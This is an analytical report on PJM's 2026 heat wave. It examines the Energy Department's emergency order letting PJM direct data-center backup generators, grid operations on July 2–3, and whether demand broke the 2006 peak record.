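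A region-wide margin also would not help if the lines into Baltimore, Washington and Virginia reached their limits. Bryson expected temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones, so air conditioning would raise demand in the area that depended on those lines. He named imports into the three zones as a possible cause of an emergency, separate from a PJM-wide generation shortage.

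That part of the region was still fairly mild when Wright signed the order on June 30. According to Dajewski, the high that day was 94 degrees in Chicago but only 89 in Washington. PJM's demand peaked at 149.7 gigawatts, within about 500 megawatts of the June 26 forecast and well below the levels PJM feared for Thursday. At 11:12 a.m. on June 30, PJM declared an EEA 1 for July 1. Six minutes later it issued a Low Voltage Alert, telling members to prepare for heavy demand that could lower voltages.

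### PJM's request of June 27

Bryson wrote to Wright on Saturday, June 27, and asked for an order by noon on Tuesday. This was PJM's third backup generator request of the year. PJM apparently used neither of the earlier orders. Wittenberg and Storrow reported that it did not call on data centers to run their generators during Winter Storm Fern or the May heat wave, which is more direct evidence of this than the lack of a published notice.

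Bryson asked for authority over backup generation at "large loads", which he defined to include data centers and other industrial and commercial sites with a combined peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at each connection point. He said the purpose was to give enough notice to the customers PJM might call on. The definition applied only to this request, and PJM might change the threshold in later ones.

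The 50-megawatt test depends on how a site connects to the grid as well as on its size. Taken literally, it would exclude a campus that drew 40 megawatts through each of two connection points, but Bryson's wording, "include, but not be limited to", left room to add sites. The test also differed from PJM's manual, which covers data centers of any size and no other customers.

As in May, Bryson promised to use nearly all of PJM's other tools first. He argued that moving large customers to their own generators could spare homes from blackouts. He did not estimate how many megawatts the order would free up, although PJM had asked utilities in April to report how much demand could switch to generators.

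Bryson again asked Wright to make clear that utilities could lawfully disconnect large customers from the grid, even though PJM had just dropped that plan from its own procedure. He may have wanted disconnection as a fallback if a data center refused to switch to its backup generators, or he may have reused wording from the May request.

Bryson also asked for the authority to cover local emergencies, such as one limited to the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones. His request included emergencies involving an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), a limit on the flow across important lines or on the voltage that supports them. Exceeding an IROL could cause failures to spread through the wider grid. This authority would let PJM act on the overloaded lines it was worried about even if it had enough generation overall.

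Finally, he asked Wright to let the generators run "notwithstanding any applicable environmental limitations", whether federal, state or local. Without a waiver, an owner that followed PJM's direction might violate its permit.

PJM posted a notice to its members about the request at 11:24 a.m. on Monday, June 29, about 36 hours before the order would take effect. PJM also posted Bryson's letter on its website but later took it down while leaving the notice up, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. The Energy Department published the letter on its page for the order.

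### What Wright granted

Wright signed Order 202-26-33 on June 30. On July 3, PJM's chief operating officer, Bresler, asked him for more time in *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* (2026), which quotes the order's main provision, paragraph A, in full. Wright issued an extension that day. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) repeats paragraph A with a new date.

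The two orders also seem to match in their other terms. In both, paragraph J sets the expiration date and the rule for renewal. The Energy Mag's account of the June order lists the same exemptions, operating limits and reporting requirement as the extension. The extension also has clauses on the duty to run, cost recovery and capacity. The June order very likely had them too, since Wright was extending the authority he had already given.

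| | What PJM requested | What Wright granted |
|---|---|---|
| Generators covered | Those at large loads, defined with a 50-megawatt threshold | Backup generation, with no size threshold in paragraph A and exemptions for critical sites |
| When PJM could use them | Before or during a regional or local energy emergency, or one involving an IROL | As a last resort before an EEA 3, or during one |
| Role of utilities | To help large customers switch, including by disconnecting them | To help carry out the order "as needed", with no mention of disconnection |
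| Environmental rules | Permission to run despite any limits | Running time limited to what PJM determines; monitoring and records required as far as feasible |
| Dates | 11:59 p.m. June 30 to 11:59 p.m. July 3 | The same |

Paragraph A of the order authorized PJM, working with transmission owners and local utilities, to direct "backup generation resources" to operate. These included standby generators, batteries and generators connected directly to a site, whether or not they were synchronized with the grid.

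The 50-megawatt threshold does not appear in paragraph A or anywhere else in the extension. The Energy Mag attributed it to PJM's request. Paragraph A does not mention data centers or large loads, so on its own it could cover a supermarket's generator. Other parts of the extension make the intended target clearer by describing backup power at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. In practice, PJM's manual narrowed the order further, to data centers that could switch within 15 minutes.

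PJM could use the generators only during an EEA 3, or as a last resort before declaring one. The EEA 1 that PJM declared on June 30 was therefore not enough to allow their use.

The trigger fits a regional shortage better than the local emergency PJM was worried about. PJM's procedures for overloaded lines do not involve EEAs, so if the lines into Washington were overloaded, PJM might have to cut off customers there without approaching an EEA 3. On a strict reading of paragraph A, PJM could not use data centers' generators before doing so.

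There are two reasons to doubt that Wright intended this. First, paragraph A explains "before declaring an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) 3" as meaning before an interruption of firm load, which is cutting off customers who have not agreed to be interrupted. PJM could treat that as the test, and it would also apply to a local emergency. Second, in the extension, Wright quoted PJM's request for authority in local and IROL emergencies and stated that he had granted it. He probably thought the June order covered those emergencies, but he left the wording that would have made this clear out of paragraph A.

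Paragraph B of the extension requires the generators covered by paragraph A to operate. PJM could choose whether to use its authority, but owners had to run their generators if PJM directed them to. When the emergency ended, owners could take enough time to shut the generators down in an orderly way. None of the clauses sets a penalty for refusing.

**Exempt sites.** Bryson had not asked for any exemptions, but Wright exempted backup generation that served a critical need, much as he had in January. His list includes hospitals, 911 call centers and water treatment plants, and it ends with "other similar facilities". Because the exemption depends on what the generator serves, the operator of a commercial data center that runs computers for a hospital or a 911 system could argue that its generators qualify. The order does not make clear who would decide, and the 15-minute deadline would leave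 little time for a dispute.

The order set no maximum number of hours that the generators could run. PJM would decide when they ran, within the emergency conditions in paragraph A. Owners still had to meet "ancillary" environmental requirements, such as monitoring and recordkeeping, to the maximum extent feasible.

Wright required compliance only with the ancillary rules, which implied that generators could exceed limits on emissions and running hours during the emergency. Wittenberg and Storrow understood the order this way, although Wright did not repeat Bryson's request to set aside all environmental limits. The extension adds that owners must comply with all applicable laws once it expires.

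The effect on a generator with a yearly cap on its hours is less clear. In the companion order for power plants, Wright stated that emergency hours and emissions would not count toward 30-day or 12-month average limits. The backup generator extension has no equivalent provision, so an owner might worry that a few hours of emergency use would leave less time for tests or real outages later in the year.

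As in January, PJM had one day to notify the Energy Department of any backup generators it directed to run. The department could also ask for information on environmental and other effects. PJM did not have to report on days when it directed no generators to run, but the companion order required daily reports on power plants that exceeded their permit limits.

The order set no price for the electricity a data center produced for itself or for the fuel it burned. Paragraph G of the extension requires affected companies to file any rate or rule changes needed to carry out the order. They must file these with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power. The paragraph also says they can recover costs through rates under Section 202(c), but it does not specify how much or who would pay.

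Paragraph I bars generators covered by the order from counting as "capacity resources". PJM pays capacity resources in advance to be available when it needs them and relies on them to meet future demand. A data center therefore could not claim capacity payments merely because the government had required its generators to be available, and PJM could not treat the generators as a substitute for supply it was supposed to have secured.

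The order lasted 72 hours, from 11:59 p.m. on June 30 to 11:59 p.m. on July 3. PJM had to request any renewal before the order expired, and Bresler requested one on July 3.

### Why the headlines disagreed

The order worked in two steps. Wright gave PJM authority it could choose to use, and if PJM used it, the owners of the generators had to comply. This is part of the reason news stories differed on whether the order allowed PJM to act, forced data centers to act, or cut their electricity. A story that mentioned only one step could easily mislead readers.

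Wittenberg and Storrow wrote that the department had given PJM permission "to potentially force" data centers to use backup diesel generators. The Energy Mag used "lets" in its headline and said in its first sentence that PJM could require data centers and other large users to run their backup power.

*US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) left out the first step, which was for PJM to direct data centers to switch to backup generators. The Energy Department had left that decision to PJM. The headline described something that could have happened under the order as if it already had. When TechRadar published the story just after noon Eastern time on July 3, PJM had warned data centers that it might direct them to switch, but it had not done so.

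A different problem was that readers unfamiliar with the term "curtail" might reasonably think PJM planned to shut data centers down. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported in Utility Dive that PJM had approval to curtail data centers and other large loads as a last resort. Fox Business used "curb" in its headline for *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026). To a grid operator, curtailing a customer means reducing the power it draws from the grid, and a data center can keep its servers running on its own generators.

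BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026) misleadingly presented the order as help for data centers. Its July 7 headline included the phrase "Data Centers Get Priority", and the story described the emergency power as being for major facilities, as though the government were reserving extra electricity for them. The story also explained, correctly, that requiring these facilities to use backup power would ease the strain on the grid for residents. It described the order as a last resort before an "Energy Emergency Alert" without giving the level, although PJM had already declared an EEA 1 on the day Wright signed the order.

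There were two orders, which added to the confusion. The Department of Energy announced them together in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026). It wrote that the power plant order "directs" PJM to dispatch particular units, while the backup generator order "authorizes" PJM to direct generators to operate. *US Issues Emergency Order For PJM Interconnection As Heatwave Looms* (Anil, 2026), a Reuters report, covered PJM's June 29 request about power plant permits, not Bryson's June 27 letter about backup generators.

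Aaron Tinjum, vice president of energy at the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Wittenberg and Storrow that data centers would use backup power "if directed and where appropriate". The order let PJM decide when that was appropriate.

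## July 1 to 7: how close PJM came to using the order

The order took effect at 11:59 p.m. on June 30. On the evenings of July 2 and July 3, PJM warned data centers that it might issue a Backup Generator Action, directing them to run on their own generators. PJM's operations log lists both warnings but no Action through July 28. According to S&P Global, PJM said on July 10 that it had not needed the Action.

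July 1 was also very hot, but PJM had much less trouble than on July 2. Demand peaked at about 161,600 megawatts, about 5,200 above PJM's forecast peak for the summer. PJM was at EEA 1 but did not call on demand response. On July 2 the grid served only about 1,100 megawatts more at its peak, yet PJM used most of its emergency steps. By then more power plants had broken down, and customers would have used several thousand megawatts more if PJM had not paid some of them to cut back.

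### The evening of July 2

On the afternoon of July 1, PJM declared an EEA 1 for July 2. Late the next morning, it started calling on demand response, beginning with the customers who needed the most notice. The times below come from the log and from PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026), which lists when each group of customers had to start cutting their power use.

| Time on July 2 | What PJM did | Where |
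|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Called pre-emergency demand response customers with two hours' notice | Whole region |
| 12:30 p.m. | Called those with one hour's notice | Whole region |
| 3:45 p.m. | Called those with 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones |
| 4:45 p.m. | Called those with 30 minutes' notice | Western zones |
| 5:00 p.m. | Called emergency demand response and declared an EEA 2 | Whole region |
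| 5:18 p.m. | Ordered emergency generation (Maximum Generation Emergency Action) | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:32 p.m. | Issued the Backup Generator Warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:36 p.m. | Issued a Deploy All Resources Action | BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones |
| 5:55 p.m. | Served the day's highest demand, 162,713 megawatts | Whole region |
| 8:20 p.m. | Lifted the Backup Generator Warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
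| 8:30 to 8:40 p.m. | Ended the Deploy All Resources Action, then emergency generation | As above |
| 9:00 to 9:30 p.m. | Released demand response customers | Whole region |

Until late afternoon, PJM was following a plan. At around 5 p.m., some generators tripped offline as demand neared its peak, and PJM took four emergency steps in 36 minutes.

PJM issued the Backup Generator Warning four minutes before the Deploy All Resources Action, although its regional procedure reverses that order. It labeled both notices "Transmission Security", which it uses for overloaded lines, but labeled the 5:18 emergency generation notice "Capacity Emergency". PJM was therefore short of generation and transmission capacity at the same time.

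The warning also covered more than the three zones with overloaded lines. It went to Dominion and the whole Mid-Atlantic part of PJM, which includes New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania. The Deploy All Resources Action covered only BGE, Pepco and Dominion. Under that action, PJM also told demand response customers in those zones to cut their power use immediately instead of waiting out their notice period.

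That left PJM with few steps before a Backup Generator Action in those three zones. It was further from one in the rest of the region. PJM never issued a region-wide Deploy All Resources Action, a load dump warning or a voltage reduction, and never declared an EEA 3.

### Generators out of service

At the July 2 peak, 18,363 megawatts of generation was out of service, according to Dajewski. That was about 3,500 megawatts more than at the previous day's peak, and about 5,600 more than the 12,800 megawatts PJM normally loses on its busiest summer days. PJM's June 27 forecast had left a cushion of about 4,500 megawatts after normal outages, so the extra outages alone were enough to use it up.

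Dajewski's preliminary breakdown of the causes of the outages includes faulty equipment, emission limits and air temperature. The heat that raised demand also reduced the output of gas turbines, because hot air is thinner. Some of the capacity counted as out therefore belonged to plants that were running but could not reach their full rating.

Dajewski told members that PJM used every available generator on July 2. Even so, the trips near 5 p.m. did not force PJM to call on its fastest reserves, which it uses after a sudden large loss of supply. The log lists only two such calls in July, on the 21st and 22nd.

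### Overloaded lines into Baltimore, Washington and Virginia

The more serious problem was getting power to the places that needed it. Transfers into the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones reached the reliability limits (IROLs) that Bryson had named in his June 27 request.

PJM issues a "post-contingency local load relief warning" each time it finds that the failure of one piece of equipment would overload another. The warning tells the local utility which equipment is at risk and what could be done about it. Dajewski counted 68 of these warnings over the week of the heat wave. By a count of the entries in PJM's log, 17 were in force in the Dominion zone at 5:55 p.m. on July 2, covering 13 lines, transformers and circuit breakers. All 17 carried a remark that only reducing load could fix the overload, because no generation or switching was available. If one of the failures had occurred, some customers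 nearby would have had to stop drawing power from the grid.

These warnings are common in northern Virginia, and most lead to no further action. One line near Gainesville was under a warning on eight of the ten days from July 6 to 15. July 2 was unusual because many warnings were in force at once, during a regional shortage.

Some of the overloaded equipment supplies Data Center Alley in northern Virginia, the world's largest concentration of data centers. *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an analysis by the power-market tracking company Grid Status, lists the Morrisville to Loudoun line and the transformers at Goose Creek and Pleasant View among the tightest points on the PJM grid that week. A data center supplied through one of these bottlenecks would have been well placed to relieve it by switching to its backup generators. This may help explain why PJM issued a Backup Generator Warning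 at 5:32 even though it still had some reserves elsewhere.

Demand in the area was also still climbing. It rose by 1,784 megawatts, or 7 percent, in the Dominion zone over the afternoon. In the zone of AEP, a utility whose territory includes much of Ohio, it rose by only 318 megawatts, or 1 percent, and peaked nearly an hour earlier.

### Fading solar power

Demand for electricity peaked at 5:55 p.m., but the job of PJM's other power plants kept getting harder after that, because the sun was going down. Grid operators track this with net load, the part of demand that wind and solar do not cover:

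net load = demand − (wind output + solar output)

When demand peaked at 5:55, net load was 148,990 megawatts, and wind and solar supplied the other 13,723. Net load peaked later in the evening, at 153,498 megawatts. Other plants then had to supply about 4,500 megawatts more than at 5:55, although customers were using less power overall.

Wind and solar output must therefore have fallen by more than 4,500 megawatts in the meantime. If demand had dropped by 2,000 megawatts, for example, their output would have had to fall by about 6,500 megawatts for net load to rise as much as it did.

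PJM had to find an extra 4,500 megawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, with more than 18,000 megawatts of generation already out. That was a good reason to keep the Backup Generator Warning in place until 8:20, nearly two and a half hours after demand peaked. Dajewski listed the net load peak among the week's challenges, both for the amount of generation PJM needed and for its ability to deliver it.

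### What closed the gap

Natural gas plants produced more than 70,000 megawatts at the July 2 evening peak, over 40 percent of the total, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). FactSet describes coal and nuclear output as flat, but *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a chart from the energy research group EPRINC, shows coal rising from 14,300 to 24,200 megawatts and gas from 43,600 to 55,000.

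The two accounts are compatible because EPRINC compared the heat wave with the week before, while FactSet looked at how output changed over each day. Owners had started many more coal plants for the heat wave and ran them steadily, while gas plants followed the daily rise and fall in demand. Some of these plants ran past their permit limits under the companion order.

PJM expected its demand response calls to cut electricity use by about 6,113 megawatts on July 2 and 5,037 on July 3. These figures are averages for 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., based on estimates PJM received from the brokers who sign up customers, though news stories often reported them as the amount customers had actually cut. The July 3 figure may be lower because many employers observed Independence Day that Friday, and closed offices and factories have less electricity use to cut.

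Some of the 6,113 megawatts of reductions was due after demand peaked. Emergency customers with an hour's notice had until 6:00 p.m. to cut their demand, and those with two hours' notice had until 7:00, except in the three zones where PJM had told everyone to cut at once. The later reductions still helped because net load was rising.

How much customers actually cut depends on meter data, which was due by September 14 according to *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026). The method of measurement is also in dispute. After PJM called on demand response on January 25, during Winter Storm Fern, it concluded that customers had delivered about 100 percent of what they owed. Its independent market monitor put the figure at about 50 percent (Monitoring Analytics, *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ*, 2026). If the monitor's figure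 also held for July 2, the actual cut would have been closer to 3,100 megawatts. This only indicates how wide the uncertainty is, because a winter Sunday is a poor guide to a summer Thursday.

Some large industrial customers cut their power use without an order from PJM. Part of what they pay for power depends on how much they draw during the five hours when PJM's demand is highest, and July 2 was clearly going to include one of those hours. Grid Status attributes the flat afternoon demand in the AEP zone to these cuts. It did not see the same pattern in other zones, including those with many data centers.

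**Exports and imports.** PJM normally sells power to its neighbors. During the heat wave, it cut about 26,500 megawatt-hours of scheduled exports, including about 4,000 that buyers had paid to have treated as firm. According to Hanson, the cuts were large enough to make PJM a net importer for parts of July 3 and 4. This suggests that it was still a net exporter on July 2.

PJM also had to cut about 12,200 megawatt-hours of imports even though power was short, again because of crowded transmission lines. Power bought from the west flows toward the east coast partly over AP South, a group of lines that feeds the Washington area and Virginia. When those lines are full, imports can make the overload worse, so PJM canceled some deliveries using a procedure called transmission loading relief.

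### Prices

Wholesale prices averaged $348 per megawatt-hour across PJM from July 1 to 3, more than five times the year-to-date average, and the hourly price peaked at $1,870, according to FactSet. In the Dominion zone, prices averaged $467 and peaked above $2,120. The average for all of July was $102, up from $59 in July 2025, according to PJM's *Markets Report* (2026).

The overloaded lines explain much of the difference in prices between places. When the lines into an area are full, it has to rely on more expensive plants nearby. At one data center substation in northern Virginia, Grid Status found that prices were often more than $500 above those in the rest of the Dominion zone during the day, and more than $1,000 above them in the evening. A small town in southern Delaware, at the end of another set of crowded lines, had prices above $4,000.

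Prices this high are an imperfect measure of how close the grid was to failing. If no plant can relieve an overloaded line, PJM's software uses a fixed penalty, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, to help set the price. PJM can trigger the penalty early by setting the line's limit in the software below its true limit, typically by 5 percent. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) argues that PJM does this far too often, and finds that these penalties were the largest cause of the rise in energy prices in the first half of 2026. A price spike in Data Center Alley could therefore mean that a line was nearly full rather than over its true limit.

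### The second warning, on July 3

Friday was easier for PJM as a whole but almost as hard for Virginia. The heat had eased in the west, where Chicago's high fell from 94 degrees to 86. Washington reached 102 and Richmond 98, both slightly hotter than the day before. Dajewski put peak demand across the region at about 159,400 megawatts, roughly 9,000 below his figure for Thursday with demand response added back. But more of that demand was in the east, so more power had to flow there over the same crowded lines. At the peak, 18,071 megawatts of generation was still out of service.

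PJM acted earlier this time, calling its first demand response customers at 11:00 a.m. and declaring an EEA 2 at 2:00 p.m., three hours sooner than on Thursday. So even the emergency customers who needed two hours' notice had to cut their power use by 4:00 p.m., well before the evening peak. PJM said it took these steps to build up reserves for the evening, according to the American Public Power Association.

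At 5:03 p.m. PJM ordered emergency generation in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones. At 5:22 it issued the second Backup Generator Warning, for the Dominion zone only. It lifted both at 7:50 p.m. and released the last demand response customers at 9:00.

This second warning was local. PJM used the "Transmission Security" version of every step it took after 5:00 p.m. except a region-wide measure to support voltage, and it did not issue a Deploy All Resources Action anywhere. At 6:32 p.m., with the warning still in force, PJM had enough power to join a 100-megawatt reserve-sharing response with New York's grid operator, which had lost several imports and generators.

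News reports that evening could leave the impression that PJM had cut customers off. AsiaOne's *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs as electricity use* (2026) said in its opening sentence that the "emergency curbs" applied to customers in emergency electricity-reduction programs, or demand response. FactSet incorrectly reported that PJM had asked data centers to supply their own power during the peak, when PJM had only asked them to be ready to do so.

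### The extension, and PJM's account of July 2

In his July 3 letter, Bresler asked Wright to extend the backup generator order through July 6. To show why PJM still needed it, he described the previous evening:

> "PJM was close to having to trigger the backup generator emergency action"

Bresler said PJM would have had to act if "certain system contingencies" had arisen. In grid operations, a contingency is the unexpected loss of a power plant, a line or other major equipment. He did not name the contingencies, but they may have included the possible failures identified in the 17 local warnings in the Dominion zone, each of which PJM could have dealt with only by reducing demand.

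The Department of Energy wrote in the extension, Order 202-26-33A, that conditions on July 2 had "nearly compelled" PJM to direct backup generators to run. This is a stronger claim than Bresler's, because it leaves out his condition that something else had to go wrong first.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) disputes that the grid was in crisis. The association, whose members include large industrial power users, calculated that PJM held about 6,500 megawatts more in reserves than it required during the hottest hours of July 2, and that even at the tightest point reserves were 55 percent above the requirement. The association has an interest in this conclusion, since it argues that PJM's rules create scarcity and make the association's members pay for it. But the conclusion fits some of PJM's own records, which show, for example, that PJM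 did not call on its fastest reserves.

The 6,500-megawatt surplus does not prove that PJM was never close to using the order. PJM had already called on demand response by then. If customers cut the full 6,113 megawatts, the surplus would have been only about 400 megawatts without those cuts. If they cut half that, it would have been about 3,400. The surplus is also a total for all of PJM, and spare generation in Ohio could not reach Virginia over lines that were already full.

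On July 2, PJM as a whole was probably still some distance from using the order, while the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones were probably one or two equipment failures away from it. Grid operators plan to withstand the loss of any single large plant or line, so being one failure away from an emergency step is less alarming than it sounds. It is still unusual for that step to be telling data centers to leave the grid within 15 minutes.

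The case for the extension rested less on demand than on Bresler's concern that days of heat would cause more plants and lines to fail. Bresler forecast a peak of 148,725 megawatts for Saturday, July 4, and 140,153 for Sunday, both well below an ordinary summer peak. (Wright's order gives the Saturday forecast as about 140,000, apparently by mistake.) Forced outages ranged from 18,100 to 19,400 megawatts between July 2 and 4, so PJM had reason to worry even with demand falling.

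Wright gave PJM until 11:59 p.m. on July 7, a day more than it had requested. In a later statement, PJM gave the end date as July 6, the date Bresler had asked for, and some news stories repeated it.

PJM did not come close to using the extension. On Friday afternoon it alerted demand response customers in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones that it might call on them on Saturday, but it did not. Thunderstorms cooled the region over the weekend, and demand on July 4 was below PJM's forecast. The only new hazard was a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance from the sun that can send stray currents through power lines. PJM had a warning in force for the storm from early Saturday until Sunday morning. It issued no further Backup Generator Warnings that week, and the order expired on July 7 without PJM directing any data center to switch to backup generators.

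## Whether July 2 broke the 2006 demand record

Measured by the power the grid delivered, July 2, 2026, did not break PJM's record. Demand peaked at 162,713 megawatts, about 2,850 less than the record of 165,563 megawatts set on August 2, 2006. PJM estimated that customers would have used 168,158 megawatts at the peak without demand response, about 2,600 more than the record. In mid-October PJM was still calling that estimate preliminary.

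News reports differed because they used different figures. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, reported on July 7 that demand had reached its second-highest level ever, and FactSet (2026) wrote that it fell short of a new peak. But on July 10, after PJM had released its estimate, Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global that PJM had broken a 20-year-old record. In PJM's own slides, Dajewski listed "record peak load served reliably" among the week's successes, although the grid never served 168,158 megawatts.

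### From the metered peak to the unrestricted peak

The 162,713 megawatts is the instantaneous demand at 5:55 p.m. PJM usually reports peaks as hourly averages, which it calls "hourly integrated" peaks. An hourly average can't exceed the highest demand within that hour and is usually a little lower. DiGangi describes the 2006 record as an hourly figure, so it should be compared with the hourly average for July 2. Energy GPS's *PJM's Summer Search* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts metered demand that day at roughly 162,200 megawatts, which would be about 3,400 megawatts below the record.

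In its January load forecast, PJM (2026) defines the unrestricted peak as the peak before any reduction for "load management or voltage reduction". Load management is PJM's term for the demand response it can order in an emergency. PJM did not lower the voltage on July 2, so the sum is:

unrestricted peak = metered peak + estimated demand response

PJM's July slides give the total of 168,158 megawatts but not the metered demand and demand response that were added together to get it. The table shows how much demand response PJM would have had to add to different metered figures to reach that total.

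| Metered figure for July 2 | Megawatts | Demand response needed to reach 168,158 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest moment, from Dajewski | 162,713 | 5,445 |
| Daily peak, from FactSet | 162,648 | 5,510 |
| Metered demand, from Energy GPS | About 162,200 | About 5,960 |
| Hourly average, if PJM added all the demand response it expected | 162,045 | 6,113 |

All four are plausible. The last row would be a reasonable average for the peak hour, 5 to 6 p.m. But PJM gave some emergency customers until 6:00 or 7:00 to cut their use, so the average reduction during that hour was probably less than 6,113 megawatts.

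A table in Dajewski's slides gives the July 2 peak as 168.3 gigawatts, although 168,158 megawatts would round to 168.2. Adding the full 6,113 megawatts to Energy GPS's figure gives about 168,300 megawatts, which may be how PJM arrived at the table's figure. The difference is about 0.1 percent and doesn't affect whether July 2 was a record.

A bigger problem is that the table adds demand response back to the July 2 figure but not to the figure for at least one earlier day, June 24, 2025. Dajewski gives 158.1 gigawatts for that day, which matches the metered figure of 158,097 megawatts in *Queue the Fireworks* (Torres 2026), a blog post from the data company Yes Energy. PJM's final unrestricted figure for that day is 160,629 megawatts.

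The same problem may affect the July 3 figure, listed in the table as 159,400 megawatts. If that figure is metered, adding the 5,037 megawatts of demand response PJM expected that day would bring it to about 164,400 megawatts. Demand on July 3 would then have been about 3,700 megawatts below that of July 2, rather than the roughly 9,000 implied by the table, and also close to the 2006 record.

### What the 2006 figure measures

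PJM itself can't have served 165,563 megawatts in 2006, because its territory was smaller then. According to the January load forecast, four zones joined later: American Transmission Systems, which covers much of northern Ohio, in 2011; Duke Energy's Ohio and Kentucky territory in 2012; East Kentucky Power Cooperative in 2013; and Ohio Valley Electric in 2018. PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks (MW)* (2025) attributes to these zones about 19,500 megawatts of that summer's weather-adjusted peak of 153,870 megawatts.

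The 2006 record must therefore be a restated figure that includes demand other grid operators were serving at the time. This is probably what Torres means by calling it "retroactively normalized". Torres also ranks July 1, 2026, second in PJM's history, behind only the 2006 record, and metered demand was higher on July 2 than on July 1. Demand on July 2 was thus very likely the highest PJM itself had ever served. In that sense, Dajewski was right that PJM had served a record load.

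The American Public Power Association, in its account of the January load forecast, and Power Magazine (2026) both give the 2006 record summer peak as 166,929 megawatts. That is 1,366 megawatts above the figure PJM used in July.

The most likely explanation is that 165,563 is a metered figure and 166,929 is an unrestricted one. Peaks in PJM's load forecast are unrestricted unless PJM notes otherwise, and its forecasters calculate them by adding load management back to metered demand. PJM's statements about the heat wave don't explain the difference, so this is an inference. If it is correct, PJM's announcement compared an unrestricted peak in 2026 with a metered one in 2006, which made the new record look larger.

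| Comparison | 2006 | July 2, 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered in both years | 165,563 MW | About 162,200 MW | About 3,400 MW lower |
| PJM's comparison in July | 165,563 MW | 168,158 MW | 2,595 MW higher |
| Unrestricted in both years | 166,929 MW | 168,158 MW | 1,229 MW higher |

The last row is the fairest test of how much power customers wanted. July 2 still comes out ahead, but by only 0.7 percent.

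### How much the record depends on demand response

Customers would have had to cut their use by about 3,400 megawatts, or 55 percent of the reduction PJM expected, for July 2 demand to pass 165,563 megawatts once those cuts are added back to Energy GPS's metered figure. To pass 166,929 megawatts, they would have had to cut about 4,700 megawatts, or 77 percent of the expected reduction.

These thresholds matter because PJM and its market monitor disagree about how much of the expected reduction customers deliver. If customers delivered only half of it on July 2, as the monitor found for January, the unrestricted peak would be about 165,300 megawatts, just below even the lower 2006 figure. The official number will presumably be based on PJM's method, which gives higher estimates of the reduction and so makes a record more likely.

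According to Torres, when day-ahead bidding closed, PJM expected demand of 166,074 megawatts for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. If that forecast was exactly right, customers cut their use by about 3,900 megawatts, and the unrestricted peak fell between the two 2006 figures. But a forecast error of only 1 percent would be about 1,700 megawatts, so the forecast can't establish whether July 2 broke the record.

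### PJM's promised confirmation

PJM spokesperson Dan Lockwood announced the estimate on July 10. He told Micek that PJM had not yet confirmed a new peak and that the estimate was "subject to confirmation in 60 days", the time PJM needs to measure demand response.

Sixty days from July 2 was August 31. According to Baker, that was also the deadline for the meter data PJM uses to pay customers for the July 2 event.

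On October 15, PJM's head of system operations still described July 2 as a "new preliminary record" of about 168,000 megawatts (Souder (2026), in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*), although the deadline for data on customers' actual cuts had passed on September 14. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026), published on November 5, gives the winter record but no final figure for July 2. The July estimate is therefore still the best available number.

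PJM may have a better figure that it hasn't publicized. It posts a list of each summer's five highest hours, with demand response added back, and it last revised the 2025 list on November 14 of that year. The final peaks for June 23 and 24, 2025, were 160,649 and 160,629 megawatts, but PJM was still quoting approximately 161,300 and 160,900 in its May 2026 summer outlook, six months after that revision.

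Besides demand response, the 2025 revisions to PJM's list accounted for certain customers' own generation in the AEP zone and in Vineland, New Jersey. If the July 2 estimate is too high by the same amount as the June 23 figure, the final peak will be about 167,500 megawatts, still above both figures for 2006.

### What each measure is good for

The metered peak shows how much power the grid had to carry, since demand that customers gave up puts no strain on lines and transformers. PJM also uses metered demand to calculate "network service peak loads", which help determine how much each utility pays for the transmission system.

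The unrestricted peak is how much customers would have used if PJM had not asked them to cut back. Planners need this figure because they count demand response as supply, like a power plant. Suppose customers want 168,000 megawatts and agree to give up 6,000. If planners forecast demand of 162,000 and also counted the 6,000 as supply, they would count the same reduction twice and could buy too little generation.

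Even the unrestricted peak leaves out some demand. It does not add back the voluntary cuts that industrial customers made to lower their future bills, because PJM did not order those cuts. PJM's forecast peaks also exclude demand met by rooftop solar, which supplies some homes and businesses without passing through the grid. There was very little rooftop solar in 2006, so total electricity use on July 2 probably exceeded the 2006 level by more than it does in PJM's figures.

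### How unusual the peak was

For nearly two decades after 2006, PJM's summer peaks stayed well below the record. Dajewski's table includes six hot days between 2012 and 2024, and the highest demand among them was 157.5 gigawatts, on July 18, 2013. Energy GPS puts the metered peak for 2022 at 147.8 gigawatts. Peaks came closer to the record in June 2025, when two days in a row ranked third and fifth in PJM's history by its preliminary figures. In July 2026, metered demand passed the 2025 peak on two consecutive days.

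The unrestricted peak on July 2 was also about 11,800 megawatts, or 7.5 percent, above PJM's forecast of 156,400 for a typical summer. It came much closer to PJM's forecast for an extreme summer, which Hanson gives as 169,126 megawatts and PJM (2026) gives as 169,128 in its summer operating study. Grid planners call this a "90/10" forecast. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability for much of PJM's territory, explains in its *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) that such a forecast has a 10 percent chance of being too low.

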